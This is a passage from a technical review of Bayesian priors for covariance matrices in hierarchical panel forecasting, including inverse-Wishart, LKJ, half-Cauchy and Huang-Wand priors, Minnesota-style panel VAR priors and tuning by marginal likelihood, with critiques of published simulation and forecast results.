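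Pesaran and colleagues also say that the prior for the error variance had relatively little influence in the two applications, whereas the priors for the parameter covariances could change accuracy substantially. They report no evidence for the first claim, because all three priors use the same settings for the error variance. The claim is probably true anyway, since the house-price panel has more than 21,000 observations in each estimation window to outweigh that prior. They may have based it on unreported runs, or they may have meant the prior on θ̄.

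### How much of it is luck

The word "serendipitous" suggests that nobody could have known which prior would work, which is fair in one sense. All three priors looked harmless, and a forecaster who picked one without thinking about the size of the coefficients would have had a gain of either 9 percent or 2 percent on house prices, depending on the pick.

But the ranking of the three was predictable. It follows from the arithmetic of one step of the sampler, and it was the same in both real panels and in all the simulated designs with 50 periods and regressors away from their averages. Most coefficients in regressions like these are slopes on past inflation or past house-price growth. For stable series, a coefficient on the last outcome must lie between −1 and 1, so its variance across units cannot exceed 1 and is usually far smaller. A forecaster could therefore have ruled out S = 10 and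 S = 100 for such a slope before seeing any data.

A poor choice of prior also did limited damage. The hierarchical forecasts beat the individual ones on average under every prior, in both applications and in every simulated design in the table. Choosing the wrong method can do much more damage. In the strong design with 100 units and 50 periods, the pooled forecast had an MSFE 46 percent above that of the individual forecast, while the worst hierarchical forecast was still 1.7 percent below it. "Highly sensitive" is therefore a fair description of the gain from partial pooling, most of which a bad prior can destroy, but a less apt description of the risk of doing worse than the individual forecasts.

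That reassurance holds only for scales that are too large, because the experiment tested none below the true variances. A prior with a tiny S and a large ν would pool the estimates too much and could do about as badly as the pooled forecast in the strong design. The three scales are also a factor of ten apart, which is too coarse to show how close S has to be to the truth. The worked calculation for one coefficient suggests that an S four times too large or too small does almost no harm, but Pesaran and colleagues did not simulate this.

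The two real panels cover a limited range of conditions too. In the April 2022 version, Pesaran and colleagues also forecast monthly returns on more than 23,000 stocks. For many of these stocks, the regressors explain less than 1 percent of the variation. Bayesian and empirical Bayes forecasts were among the few that beat a simple historical average for most stocks. Later versions dropped this application, so there are no results for the three priors in a panel where nearly complete pooling is likely to be best. The simulations suggest that S would matter most in such a panel, though the large number of stocks would make it matter less.

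### Scoring forecasts and scoring Σ

Other experiments with priors for a covariance matrix mostly measure the accuracy of parameter estimates, not forecasts. Alvarez, Niemi and Simpson compared the estimated standard deviations and correlations with the true ones, and Kass and Natarajan scored the estimate of a single variance. Fewer experiments vary a prior and score the forecasts. Among those that do, Zellner and Hong forecast growth rates using a prior with only one adjustable number, and Liu varied the shape of the distribution of unit effects.

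A prior can do badly on parameter recovery and still forecast well. In the one-coefficient example with 100 periods, S = 1 gives an estimated variance of 0.06, three times the true variance, which a study of parameter recovery would count as a serious failure. Yet the MSFE is only about 0.1 percent higher than with the best possible weight.

When the true variance is zero, a smaller error in the estimated variance can do more harm to the forecast. With 1,000 units, 50 periods and S = 1, the estimated variance of a slope that is the same for all units settles at about 0.016, a smaller absolute error than the 0.04 in the previous case. Yet this gives each unit's own estimate 44 percent of the weight, when the right weight is zero. It raises the MSFE by about 0.4 percent per slope when the regressor is one standard deviation from its average, several times the loss in the previous case. The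 loss depends on the error in the variance relative to the sampling variance of the units' estimates, so the priors that recover Σ best need not forecast best.

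## Priors built on standard deviations and correlations

A forecaster who expects the intercepts to differ widely and the slopes hardly at all needs a prior that can express both beliefs. The alternatives to the inverse-Wishart describe Σ by the standard deviation of each coefficient across units and the correlations between coefficients. These quantities are easier to think about than the entries of a scale matrix.

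### Splitting Σ in two

Every covariance matrix factors into

Σ = DRD

where D is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations τ_1, …, τ_K and R is the matrix of correlations. With two coefficients, the entries of Σ are τ_1², τ_2² and ρτ_1τ_2. Barnard, McCulloch and Meng (2000), in *Modeling Covariance Matrices in Terms of Standard Deviations and Correlations*, gave D and R separate priors, an approach that statisticians call the separation strategy.

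Modeling the standard deviations and correlations separately removes two defects of the inverse-Wishart prior. First, each standard deviation gets its own prior, so the forecaster can be vague about the spread of the intercepts and precise about the spread of the slopes. If log τ has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, the 90 percent range for τ runs from a fifth of its median to five times its median. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the range is only 0.7 to 1.4 times the median. Second, the correlations no longer depend on the variances. When Alvarez and colleagues drew 10,000 matrices from several priors, large variances went with strong correlations under the inverse-Wishart but not under the separated prior.

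Barnard and colleagues obtained R by drawing a matrix from an inverse-Wishart distribution and rescaling it to have ones on the diagonal. Many analysts now use the LKJ prior instead, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, who published it in 2009. Its density is

p(R) ∝ |R|^(η−1)

For two coefficients, |R| is 1 − ρ². With η = 1, all valid correlation matrices are equally probable, and a larger η favours weak correlations.

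With η = 1 the LKJ prior makes all valid correlation matrices equally probable, but it favors weak correlations when there are many coefficients. Under the LKJ prior each correlation has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(2η + K − 1), which for η = 1 is 0.58 with two coefficients, 0.33 with eight and 0.18 with thirty. The standard deviation shrinks because the correlations have to be consistent with one another (there are 28 among eight coefficients), and few valid matrices contain many strong ones. Adding a regressor to the model therefore tightens the prior on the correlation between any two existing coefficients. Alvarez and colleagues left the LKJ prior out of their comparison because it concentrates near zero correlation above about ten dimensions.

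Separation by itself doesn't allow complete pooling. Barnard and colleagues gave the standard deviations log-normal priors, whose density falls to zero at τ = 0, though much more gently than the inverse-Wishart's. A very wide log-normal has the opposite problem, because it puts too much probability near zero. Alvarez and colleagues appear to have used a standard deviation of 100 for log τ in their simulations, which puts 48 percent of the prior probability on values of τ below 0.01 and less than 2 percent between 0.01 and 1. This did no harm in their study, because they observed the variables directly and the data ruled out tiny variances. Panel data never rule out a variance of zero, so they would have to favour a τ between 0.01 and 1 by a factor of 26 just to make it as probable as a τ below 0.01.

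Separation also takes more computing time, because the conditional distribution of Σ no longer has a standard form and the Gibbs sampler cannot draw it in one step. Lock, Kohli and Bose (2017), in *Detecting Multiple Random Changepoints in Bayesian Piecewise Growth Mixture Models*, still left correlations out altogether. They gave all the random coefficients independent priors because they considered the inverse-Wishart biased and the more flexible priors slow to converge. This is less of a problem in the software package Stan, which uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation method that updates all the unknowns at once and does not need standard conditional distributions.

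### Standard deviations that can be zero

The half-t prior, which Gelman recommended for standard deviations, has density

p(τ) ∝ [1 + (τ/A)²/ν]^(−(ν+1)/2) for τ > 0

where A is the scale and ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how quickly the tail declines. With ν = 1 it is the half-Cauchy distribution, and as ν grows it approaches the half-normal. Whatever the settings, the density is highest at zero and nearly flat for values of τ well below A.

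The prior affects pooling through the weight that a forecast puts on the common mean, V/(V + τ²), where V is the sampling variance of a unit's own estimate. Polson and Scott show that a half-Cauchy prior on τ with scale √V gives this weight a U-shaped distribution, symmetric around one half. The table compares the half-Cauchy with the inverse-gamma(½, ½) prior on τ²/V, which they use as the conventional alternative.

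| Weight on the common mean | Prior probability, half-Cauchy | Prior probability, inverse-gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 20% | 26% |
| Above 0.9 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Above 0.99 | 6% | practically zero |

The two priors treat very different units almost alike. They disagree about nearly identical units.

Polson and Scott also compared the half-Cauchy with the James–Stein estimator, the classical shrinkage rule behind Efron and Morris's baseball forecasts. They used a non-Bayesian measure, the mean squared error over repeated samples with the true values held fixed. With 7 and with 15 true values to estimate, the half-Cauchy did better when all of them were near the value the estimates are shrunk toward, and it was competitive elsewhere. Some related priors gained more near that value, but only by doing worse than no shrinkage for other true values. The comparison assumes a known noise variance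 and a single τ, and Polson and Scott leave open how to choose the scale A.

The one-coefficient example shows how much that scale matters in a panel of 100 units with T = 20. The table gives the posterior mean weight on each unit's own estimate, for a panel whose estimates scatter exactly as much as expected. The inverse-Wishart columns use ν = 3 and set S to the square of the scale, so that both priors refer to a standard deviation of similar size.

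| Scale for τ | True variance 0.0208, half-Cauchy | True variance 0.0208, inverse-Wishart | Identical units, half-Cauchy | Identical units, inverse-Wishart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Best weight | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

If the units differ, the two priors forecast about equally well when the scale is near the right value. When the scale is far too large, the excess error under the inverse-Wishart rises from 0.023 to 0.048, while under the half-Cauchy it stays at 0.0147, the lowest attainable value. The half-Cauchy forecast barely changes because the half-Cauchy density is as flat around τ = 0.14 with scale 10 as with scale 1.

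A scale that is much too small makes forecasts somewhat worse. With a half-Cauchy scale of 0.01, about a fourteenth of the true standard deviation, the weight falls to 0.12 and the excess error rises to 0.017, which is still below the 0.021 of complete pooling. The half-Cauchy's slowly declining tail lets the data move τ away from the prior, whereas a half-normal prior with the same scale would keep the estimate close to zero.

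### A half-t prior that keeps the Gibbs sampler

Huang and Wand (2013), in *Simple Marginally Noninformative Prior Distributions for Covariance Matrices*, found a way to have half-t standard deviations without giving up the convenient sampler. They kept the inverse-Wishart but made its scale matrix random:

Σ given a_1, …, a_K ~ inverse-Wishart(ν + K − 1, 2ν diag(1/a_1, …, 1/a_K))

a_k ~ inverse-gamma(½, 1/A_k²), independently for each coefficient

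Here ν is the degrees of freedom of the half-t, and the second argument of the inverse-Wishart is the whole scale matrix, written νS in earlier sections.

With one coefficient, a few lines show why this works. Given a, the density of τ is proportional to a^(−ν/2) τ^(−ν−1) exp[−ν/(aτ²)], which vanishes at τ = 0. Multiplying by the density of a and integrating a out leaves

τ^(−(ν+1)) × (ν/τ² + 1/A²)^(−(ν+1)/2) = (ν + τ²/A²)^(−(ν+1)/2)

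The powers of τ cancel, leaving the half-t density, which is positive at zero. The mixture therefore allows complete pooling, even though each of its inverse-Wishart components excludes it.

The sampler changes very little. The step for Σ is the same as before, with 2ν diag(1/a_k) in place of the fixed matrix νS, and one new step draws each a_k:

a_k ~ inverse-gamma((ν + K)/2, ν(Σ⁻¹)_kk + 1/A_k²)

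If the current Σ has a small variance for coefficient k, then (Σ⁻¹)_kk is large, the next a_k tends to be large, and the prior's contribution 2ν/a_k shrinks. The scale of the prior therefore adapts to the variance instead of keeping it from becoming small. In the one-coefficient example with ν = 2, the prior adds about 0.07 to a sum of squares of about 2, compared with 3 for the inverse-Wishart with S = 1.

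The mixture also determines the prior for each correlation:

p(ρ) ∝ (1 − ρ²)^(ν/2−1)

| ν | Shape of the density | Probability that the correlation exceeds 0.5 in size | Probability that it exceeds 0.9 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U-shaped, highest near −1 and 1 | 67% | 29% |
| 2 | Uniform | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | Hump around zero | 21% | 0.2% |

Each coefficient has its own scale A_k, but a single ν governs the tails of all the standard deviations and the shape of all the correlations. A forecaster who wants half-Cauchy standard deviations therefore has to accept a prior that favours extreme correlations. The inverse-Wishart has a more severe form of this problem because it uses one ν for every variance. Unlike the LKJ prior, this prior stays the same for the remaining coefficients when the forecaster drops a regressor.

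Some dependence between variances and correlations also remains. Alvarez and colleagues saw it in their draws, though it was weaker than under the inverse-Wishart. Its size can be calculated from Huang and Wand's formula for the joint density. With ν = 2 and two coefficients that have the same scale A and equal variances, the correlation exceeds 0.5 in absolute value with probability 35 percent if the variances are a quarter of A², 46 percent if they equal A², and 70 percent if they are four times A². The corresponding probabilities under the inverse-Wishart were 0.7, 25 and 75 percent. With a large A, the variances usually lie well below A², where the new prior favours weak correlations only mildly. Huang and Wand claim only that their prior is uninformative about each standard deviation and correlation taken singly, and they suspect that no prior for a whole covariance matrix can be uninformative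 about all of them jointly.

They tested the prior on 1,000 simulated data sets for each of three sample sizes. Each data set had ten variables with variances of 1, and 10 of the 45 correlations differed from zero. With 20 observations, their prior reduced the average error relative to an inverse-Wishart prior by 47 percent for the variances, 27 percent for the correlations that were truly zero and 11 percent for the nonzero correlations. With 60 observations, the reductions were 15, 9 and 3 percent. The inverse-Wishart had 0.02 degrees of freedom, which makes it improper for ten variables, so these figures do not measure the gain over the usual default of ν = K + 1.

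### When the scale still matters

Huang and Wand also fitted a model to the weekly weights of 48 pigs, giving each pig its own intercept and growth rate. They rescaled the data to lie between 0 and 1 and set the prior scale A to 100,000. The estimates looked sensible because 48 pigs weighed over nine weeks provide enough information about the standard deviations of the intercepts and growth rates. Such a large scale is risky when the data are less informative.

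Lock and colleagues showed what can go wrong in a model that describes each person's path over time as a line whose slope changes at one or more turning points and sorts people into unobserved groups. They simulated 100 data sets of 60 people, with 48 in one group and 12 in the other. The true parameter values were estimates from an experiment that tracked computer-mouse movements. The researchers then fitted the model with a half-Cauchy prior of scale 25 on every standard deviation, a default in one software package, and again with a half-Cauchy prior whose scale they adapted to each coefficient. The table gives the average slope estimates for the smaller group.

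| Standard deviation across people | True value | Adapted scale | Scale 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial slope | 0.008 | 0.017 | 5.12 |
| Change in slope at first turning point | 0.027 | 0.027 | 8.61 |
| Change in slope at second turning point | 0.068 | 0.081 | 8.51 |

With a scale of 25, the estimates are more than a hundred times too large, and forecasts based on them would not pool at all. In the larger group, the same prior gave estimates of 0.010, 0.065 and 0.103, against true values of 0.010, 0.064 and 0.079. The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior did even worse because numerical errors stopped the sampler on every data set.

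Twelve people should be enough to rule out a standard deviation of 5 when the true value is 0.03. The unobserved groups probably explain the failure. In some passes the sampler may assign almost nobody to the small group, so that group's standard deviations come from the prior alone. A half-Cauchy with scale 25 has a median of 25 and an infinite mean, so a modest share of such passes can dominate the average. An ordinary panel has no unobserved groups, but a forecaster whose model sorts units into unknown clusters runs the same risk.

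To remedy this, Lock and colleagues worked out a plausible upper limit for each standard deviation and chose A so that 90 percent of the prior lay below it. For a slope, the limit was the standard deviation of the outcome divided by that of time. Since 90 percent of a half-Cauchy lies below 6.3 times its scale, A was about a sixth of the limit. This rule adjusts automatically to the units of measurement. The estimated spread of the turning points in the small group was still about twice the true value.

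### Testing each coefficient for heterogeneity

Pick uses the Huang and Wand prior to ask which coefficients differ across units at all. Each standard deviation has a prior that mixes two half-t distributions,

τ_j ~ κ_j half-t(ν, a_1j) + (1 − κ_j) half-t(ν, a_0j)

where κ_j is either 0 or 1. The scale a_0j is so small that the coefficient is practically the same for all units, and a_1j is large enough to allow real differences. The sampler draws κ_j along with everything else, and the share of draws with κ_j = 1 estimates the probability that the coefficient is heterogeneous. A similar mixture of two normal distributions tests whether the mean of each coefficient is zero.

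Pick sets ν = 6. A half-Cauchy would be vaguer, but it would make the narrow and wide distributions harder to tell apart and would favour extreme correlations. The square of a_0j is a small fraction of the typical sampling variance of the units' estimates. The square of a_1j is 1,000 times the square of a_0j, so a_1j is about 32 times a_0j. Each κ_j equals 1 with prior probability 0.25.

The data are the consumer-price and house-price panels of Pesaran and colleagues, with each series' mean removed. For consumer prices, Pick uses 184 series over 202 months, from 2006 to 2022. The table shows the probability of heterogeneity under a tight and a looser setting of the narrow distribution. Where two numbers appear, they come from different priors on the mean.

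| Consumer-price regressor | Tight setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's inflation | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Common factor | 1.00 | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| Default yield | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Term spread | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Pick concludes that the coefficients on past inflation and on the common factor differ across price series. For past inflation, whether the coefficient differs depends on how much variation counts as negligible. The two distributions cross at a standard deviation of about 0.007 in the tight setting and 0.067 in the looser one. Evidence that a coefficient varies by more than 0.007 does little to show whether pooling it would harm a forecast.

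The house-price results are less clear. In the tight setting, the probabilities of heterogeneity were 0.36 to 0.53 for an area's own past growth, 0.61 to 0.72 for past growth in nearby areas, and about 0.5 for the regional and national averages. In the looser setting, all four were within 0.01 of 0.25. The mean coefficients showed that an area's own past growth and past growth in nearby areas substitute for each other, and the prior determined which one the model included and which it dropped.

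A probability of 0.25 equals the prior, and it appears suspiciously often here. If a coefficient were the same for all units, the narrow distribution should fit much better than the wide one, and the probability of heterogeneity should fall well below 0.25. The lowest value in both panels and all settings is 0.244. The sampler in Pick's appendix may explain this. It draws κ_j by comparing the density of a_j conditional on Σ under the two scales, whereas Bayes' rule requires the prior density of a_j under each. When ν(Σ⁻¹)_jj is much larger than both 1/a_0j² and 1/a_1j², the printed ratio is close to 1 regardless of the data. If the code follows the appendix, the method can find evidence for heterogeneity but hardly any for homogeneity.

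Pick selects models but does not test forecasts. A forecaster does not need to choose one model, because averaging forecasts over the draws weights each combination of pooled and unpooled coefficients by its posterior probability. In the consumer-price panel, no combination accounted for more than 17 percent of the draws.

### Evidence on forecasts

Separation priors are now used routinely. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares about 100 centres of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Huang, Li and colleagues split the covariance matrix across centres into standard deviations with half-normal priors and a correlation matrix with an LKJ prior, η = 2. They set the prior scales to suit the application and fit the model in Stan. In simulations based on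 the programme, their models estimated the centres' relative effects more accurately than methods that treat estimated parameters as known, except in one setting where the best methods were about equal. All their models use the same kind of prior for this matrix, so the gain does not show that the prior is better than an inverse-Wishart.

Tzai, Ntzoufras and Bozza (2026), in *Bayesian Handwriting Evidence Evaluation using MANOVA via Fourier-Based Extracted Features*, changed the prior while keeping the model for the data fixed. They used nine measurements of each handwritten letter, from 13 people, to try to tell whether two samples came from the same writer. The combination of log-normal standard deviations and an LKJ prior performed best overall, ahead of two versions built on the inverse-Wishart.

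None of the comparisons with the inverse-Wishart in this section measures out-of-sample forecast errors in a panel. One is about telling writers apart, and the others score estimates of standard deviations and correlations. The case for these priors in forecasting therefore rests on arithmetic, which a simulation could check. In the design of Pesaran and colleagues where only the intercepts vary, with 100 units and 50 periods, a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 would put a weight of about 0.07 on each unit's own slope estimates, against 0.73 under the inverse-Wishart with S = 1. The two slopes would then add only about 0.0002 to the MSFE, and the MSFE ratio should fall from 0.949 to almost 0.924, the ratio for the random effects forecast.

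## Setting the prior's tightness from the data: panel vector autoregressions and hold-out tests

A prior with a separate standard deviation for every coefficient needs enough units to estimate each one. Some forecasting models have more than a hundred coefficients per country and data on fewer than ten countries. Forecasters using such models usually fix the relative sizes of the variances in Σ in advance and estimate only their overall scale from the data. They write Σ = τ²L, where L is a known matrix and τ² is a single unknown. A small τ² makes the prior tight, so the forecasts pool strongly across countries.

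### Counting the coefficients

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several variables together by regressing each one on the recent past of all of them. A panel VAR does this for many countries. In the simplest version, each country has its own VAR, and a common distribution links the countries' coefficients, as in the Lindley-Smith model. A more general version also lets each country's variables depend on the past values of every other country's variables. Bai, Carriero and colleagues (2022), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in a Multi-country Context*, use the second version to forecast output growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate in the G7 countries. With four lags, each of the 21 equations has 84 lag coefficients and a constant, for a total of 1,785 coefficients.

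Even the simpler version has too many coefficients for an unrestricted Σ. *Responses to Monetary Policy Shocks in the East and the West* (Jarociński, 2004) estimated monthly VARs with four variables (output, prices, an interest rate and the exchange rate), six lags and eight regressors for world conditions. Excluding country-specific terms, each country has 32 coefficients in each of four equations, or 128 in total. Σ would therefore have 8,256 distinct entries, and the main western panel had only five countries. An inverse-Wishart prior for Σ needs at least 128 degrees of freedom, so it would outweigh the data from the five countries by more than 25 to one.

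### The Minnesota pattern

The usual source for the shape L is a prior that Robert Litterman, Thomas Doan and Christopher Sims developed for single-country VARs in the 1980s, known as the Minnesota prior. Its mean is 1 for the coefficient on a variable's own previous value and 0 for all others, because many economic series behave almost like random walks. Its variances follow a pattern with three settings:

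own lag l: a / l^d

lag l of variable n in the equation for variable m: (b / l^d) × σ_m²/σ_n²

Here σ_m² is the noise variance from a simple autoregression for variable m. The setting d makes distant lags more likely to be negligible, and b is normally smaller than a because a variable's own past tends to matter most.

The ratio σ_m²/σ_n² rescales the prior variance whenever the forecaster changes a variable's units, which avoids the dependence on units that makes an identity matrix a poor choice of S.

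The original Minnesota pattern ignores which country a variable belongs to, so in a multi-country VAR it treats French inflation and German inflation as two unrelated variables. Korobilis (2015), in *Prior selection for panel vector autoregressions*, argues that many VAR priors are unsuitable for several countries for reasons like this, and proposes priors that can also group similar countries. A simpler adaptation keeps the Minnesota variances but applies them to the differences between countries.

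### One number for all differences between countries

Jarociński's prior for country i is θ_i ~ N(θ̄, τ²L_i). L_i is diagonal and contains only the ratios σ_m²/σ_n², with no lag decay and no distinction between own and other lags. The intercepts have a flat prior, so the model pools only the slopes.

For the euro-area countries, Jarociński gave τ² a flat prior. A flat prior on log τ, the more common choice, would have put infinite mass near complete pooling. τ² is easy to estimate here because every coefficient carries information about it. Five countries with 128 coefficients each provide 512 independent squared deviations from the common mean, which would determine τ² to within about 6 percent if the coefficients were known exactly. The coefficients are estimated with noise, but the posterior for τ² was still narrow. Estimated responses to an interest rate shock looked almost the same at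 the 5th and 95th percentiles of τ².

The hyperprior mattered more in the eastern panel, which covered the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia and had shorter samples. With the flat prior, the posterior mean of τ² was six times the euro area's. Jarociński then replaced the flat prior with one fitted to the euro-area posterior, arguing that nothing suggested in advance that the eastern countries were less alike. The estimate fell to twice the euro area's. The region's average response hardly changed, but the error bands narrowed. For an individual country, a threefold reduction in τ² can cut the weight on its own data in a coefficient estimate from a half to a quarter.

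Jarociński (2010) compares monetary policy in the two regions, which does not require a forecast test, and the study includes none. It pools countries because the samples are short.

Using a single τ² means assuming that L has the right shape. In *Responses to Monetary Policy Shocks in the East and West of Europe*, a discussion of the paper at the European Central Bank, Kaufmann (2009) suggested letting the tightness differ by country, variable or time. In the country version, country i has variance τ²/g_i, where g_i comes from a gamma distribution with mean 1. Averaging over g_i turns the normal second stage into a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails let one unusual country keep its own estimates without loosening the prior for the rest. The variable version would let output equations differ across countries more than price equations do.

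### Nine settings for the G7

Canova and Ciccarelli (2004), in *Forecasting and turning point predictions in a Bayesian panel VAR model*, forecast output growth in the G7 from quarterly data on output, real stock returns and real money in all seven countries (21 variables). Each country's coefficients are the sum of a fixed part, which differs between countries, and a part that changes over time and is common to all. They estimated the model on data from 1973 to 1988 and tested its forecasts on 1989 to 1993.

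One version of their model has nine prior settings, which they chose by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density the model gives to the estimation sample. The setting for differences between countries came out at 0.12. This is the standard deviation across countries of a coefficient on a first lag of a domestic variable, in the scaled units of the Minnesota pattern. The estimated decay lowers this standard deviation to 0.03 at the second lag, and it is below 0.001 for other countries' variables. The search also set the prior standard deviation of the common mean to 0.0004. The prior therefore practically determines the vector towards which each country's fixed coefficients are pulled, so most of the information shared between countries must come through the common time-varying part.

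The other version is fully hierarchical, with inverse-Wishart priors on the covariance matrices. Each equation has at least 21 regressors, and the main prior for differences between countries has more degrees of freedom than there are regressors. The panel adds 21 degrees of freedom, so the prior still has more influence than the data.

The table gives Theil's U for output growth, averaged over the seven countries. Lower is better.

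| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Growth equation, least squares | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Growth equation, exchangeable prior | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Growth equation, g-prior | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Separate VARs, no prior | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Separate VARs, Minnesota prior | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 21-variable VAR, Minnesota prior | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Panel VAR, nine tuned settings | 0.81 | 0.86 |
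| Panel VAR, fully hierarchical | 0.80 | 0.85 |

One quarter ahead, most of the gain over separate VARs without a prior comes from the Minnesota prior, which lowers the average U from 0.92 to 0.84. The models that add the other countries' data lower it by another 0.03 or 0.04. But the 21-variable VAR, whose prior does not pool coefficients across countries, does as well as the tuned panel VAR. Four quarters ahead, the best panel VAR only matches separate VARs with a Minnesota prior. The test covers only 20 quarters, so differences of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

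Later work has relaxed the fixed pattern instead of tuning it. Bai and colleagues estimate a scale for each block of coefficients and another for each coefficient. In their best-known version, the horseshoe, the scales have half-Cauchy priors. The horseshoe was the most accurate for inflation and gave the best density forecasts of output growth and the interest rate, though other methods gave better point forecasts of those two variables. Multi-country models were generally more accurate than single-country ones. Bai and colleagues' priors mostly shrink coefficients towards zero. Prüser and Blagov (2023), in *Improving inference and forecasting in VAR models using cross-sectional information*, combine this shrinkage with pooling between pairs of countries, and report that the combination makes the estimates more precise and improves forecasts.

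### Labour markets in 189 countries

With many more countries, a forecaster can estimate part of the prior's shape as well. *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak, 2026) describes software written for the International Labour Organization. The software uses annual data from 1991 to 2024 to forecast the logarithm of GDP and the unemployment, employment and participation rates for 189 countries.

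With one lag and an intercept, each country has 20 coefficients, so a free Σ would have 210 distinct entries. The package reduces them to 15 by assuming that

covariance of the coefficient on regressor k in equation m with that on regressor l in equation n = v_kl × ψ_mn

where ψ_mn is the covariance of the noise in equations m and n, and v_kl is an entry of a 5 by 5 matrix that the model estimates. This matrix has an inverse-Wishart prior with five degrees of freedom, and all four equations in all 189 countries are informative about it. They contribute 756 degrees of freedom, so the prior has little influence. The prior's overall scale is also random, with an exponential distribution, which allows the whole matrix to be much smaller than the default scale.

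Under this assumption, the prior variances of the coefficients on any two regressors have the same ratio in every equation. The prior therefore cannot let the coefficient on past unemployment vary freely in the unemployment equation while holding it close to the common mean in the GDP equation. The Minnesota pattern makes this distinction through a and b.

Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak do not report the estimated matrix, but one of their examples gives an idea of it. In Australia's unemployment equation, the coefficient on last year's unemployment has a posterior mean of −0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.92. Data can only reduce the uncertainty in a normal prior of known variance, so the estimated prior must give this coefficient a standard deviation across countries of roughly 0.9 or more. That is very loose for a coefficient on a past outcome. The employment rate is the participation rate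 minus the unemployed share of the population, so the three labour market rates are almost exactly related. This is probably why the prior is so loose, since the data determine combinations of the three coefficients well but each one badly. The forecast for Australia is still sensible, at 4.0 percent unemployment with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The package also offers Jarociński's model, but with an inverse-gamma prior on τ² whose two parameters are both 0.001. This prior is nearly flat on log τ, which Jarociński avoided. It should do no harm with 189 countries, where the data rule out complete pooling, but it would be a risky default for a panel of four countries.

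To test forecasts, Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak estimated their country-specific model on the first 20 years, forecast the next year, added that year to the sample and repeated this 14 times. They compared it with two models that force all countries in a group to have identical coefficients, one grouping countries by world region and the other by income level. The table gives each grouped model's average log predictive score minus that of the country-specific model, and the ratio of the grouped model's root mean squared error for Poland to the country-specific model's. A negative difference or a ratio above 1 favours the country-specific model.

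| Variable | Log score, regions | Log score, income groups | Poland, regions | Poland, income groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −0.46 | −0.62 | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.99 | −1.07 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Employment rate | −1.54 | −1.86 | 1.67 | 3.11 |
| Participation rate | −1.88 | −2.17 | 3.00 | 4.96 |
| All four | −4.06 | −4.59 | 1.79 | 3.07 |

The log scores clearly favour partial pooling. For unemployment, the country-specific model's density at the actual outcome was, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the regional model's. The Polish results are mixed. Three of the ratios are below one, although Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak describe them all as greater than one. The regional model's error for Polish unemployment was 42 percent smaller than the country-specific model's.

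The grouped models are weak benchmarks because they also give all countries in a group the same intercept and noise distribution. Pooled regressions with one intercept forecast migration to Germany poorly for the same reason. The package can estimate a separate VAR for each country, the natural benchmark for partial pooling, but the published comparison leaves it out.

### Tuning by the marginal likelihood

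Canova and Ciccarelli used the marginal likelihood to choose their settings. It averages the density of the data over all coefficient values that the prior allows. It is also a record of forecasts, because it factors into

p(y_1) × p(y_2 given y_1) × … × p(y_T given y_1, …, y_T−1)

where y_t holds all units' outcomes in period t. Each factor is the density that the model, using earlier periods only, gave to the next outcome. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore picks the tightness that would have produced the best one-step density forecasts over the sample, starting from the prior alone.

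In the one-coefficient example, each unit's least-squares estimate is normal around the common mean with variance τ² + V. The marginal likelihood is highest when τ² equals the scatter of the estimates minus V, or zero if this is negative. Unlike the usual plug-in estimate of Σ, this subtracts the sampling noise. The table shows how clearly the marginal likelihood, given as a fraction of its maximum, distinguishes between values of τ² when T = 20, the common mean is known, and the estimates scatter exactly as expected.

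| Coefficient variance τ² | 18 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 0.0052 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 0.0208 (true value) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0833 | 0.23 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.0000001 | practically zero |

Data from 18 units are enough to rule out a variance of 1, which is a plausible value under an inverse-Wishart prior with an identity scale matrix. But they are barely enough to distinguish the true variance from zero, so a forecaster who chooses the variance that maximizes the likelihood would often end up with complete pooling by chance.

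Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, treat the tightness of a VAR's prior as an unknown with its own hyperprior. The posterior for the tightness is proportional to the hyperprior multiplied by the marginal likelihood, and the forecast averages over this posterior. They found that this method worked very well in out-of-sample forecasts. They study a single VAR, in which many coefficients share each tightness setting, so the data are informative about it. Forecasters often tune only some of the settings. Bai and colleagues describe a euro-area study by Angelini and others that took some values from this procedure and fixed the weights on other variables and other countries in advance.

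When the panel is small, averaging over τ² brings back the problem it was meant to solve. With 18 units, the marginal likelihood at τ² = 0 is more than half its maximum, so the hyperprior largely determines how much of the posterior lies close to complete pooling.

The marginal likelihood can also change enormously while the forecasts barely change. Suppose the forecaster widens the prior variance of a common mean coefficient from 1 to 1,000,000, as some of the priors that Pesaran and colleagues compared do. The prior density near the plausible values falls by a factor of 1,000, and so does the marginal likelihood. With three coefficients the factor is a billion. Yet the forecasts should hardly move, because data from 100 units determine the common mean almost completely. Marginal likelihoods are therefore safe for comparing values of τ² with everything else fixed, but not for comparing priors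 that also differ in how vague they are about the mean.

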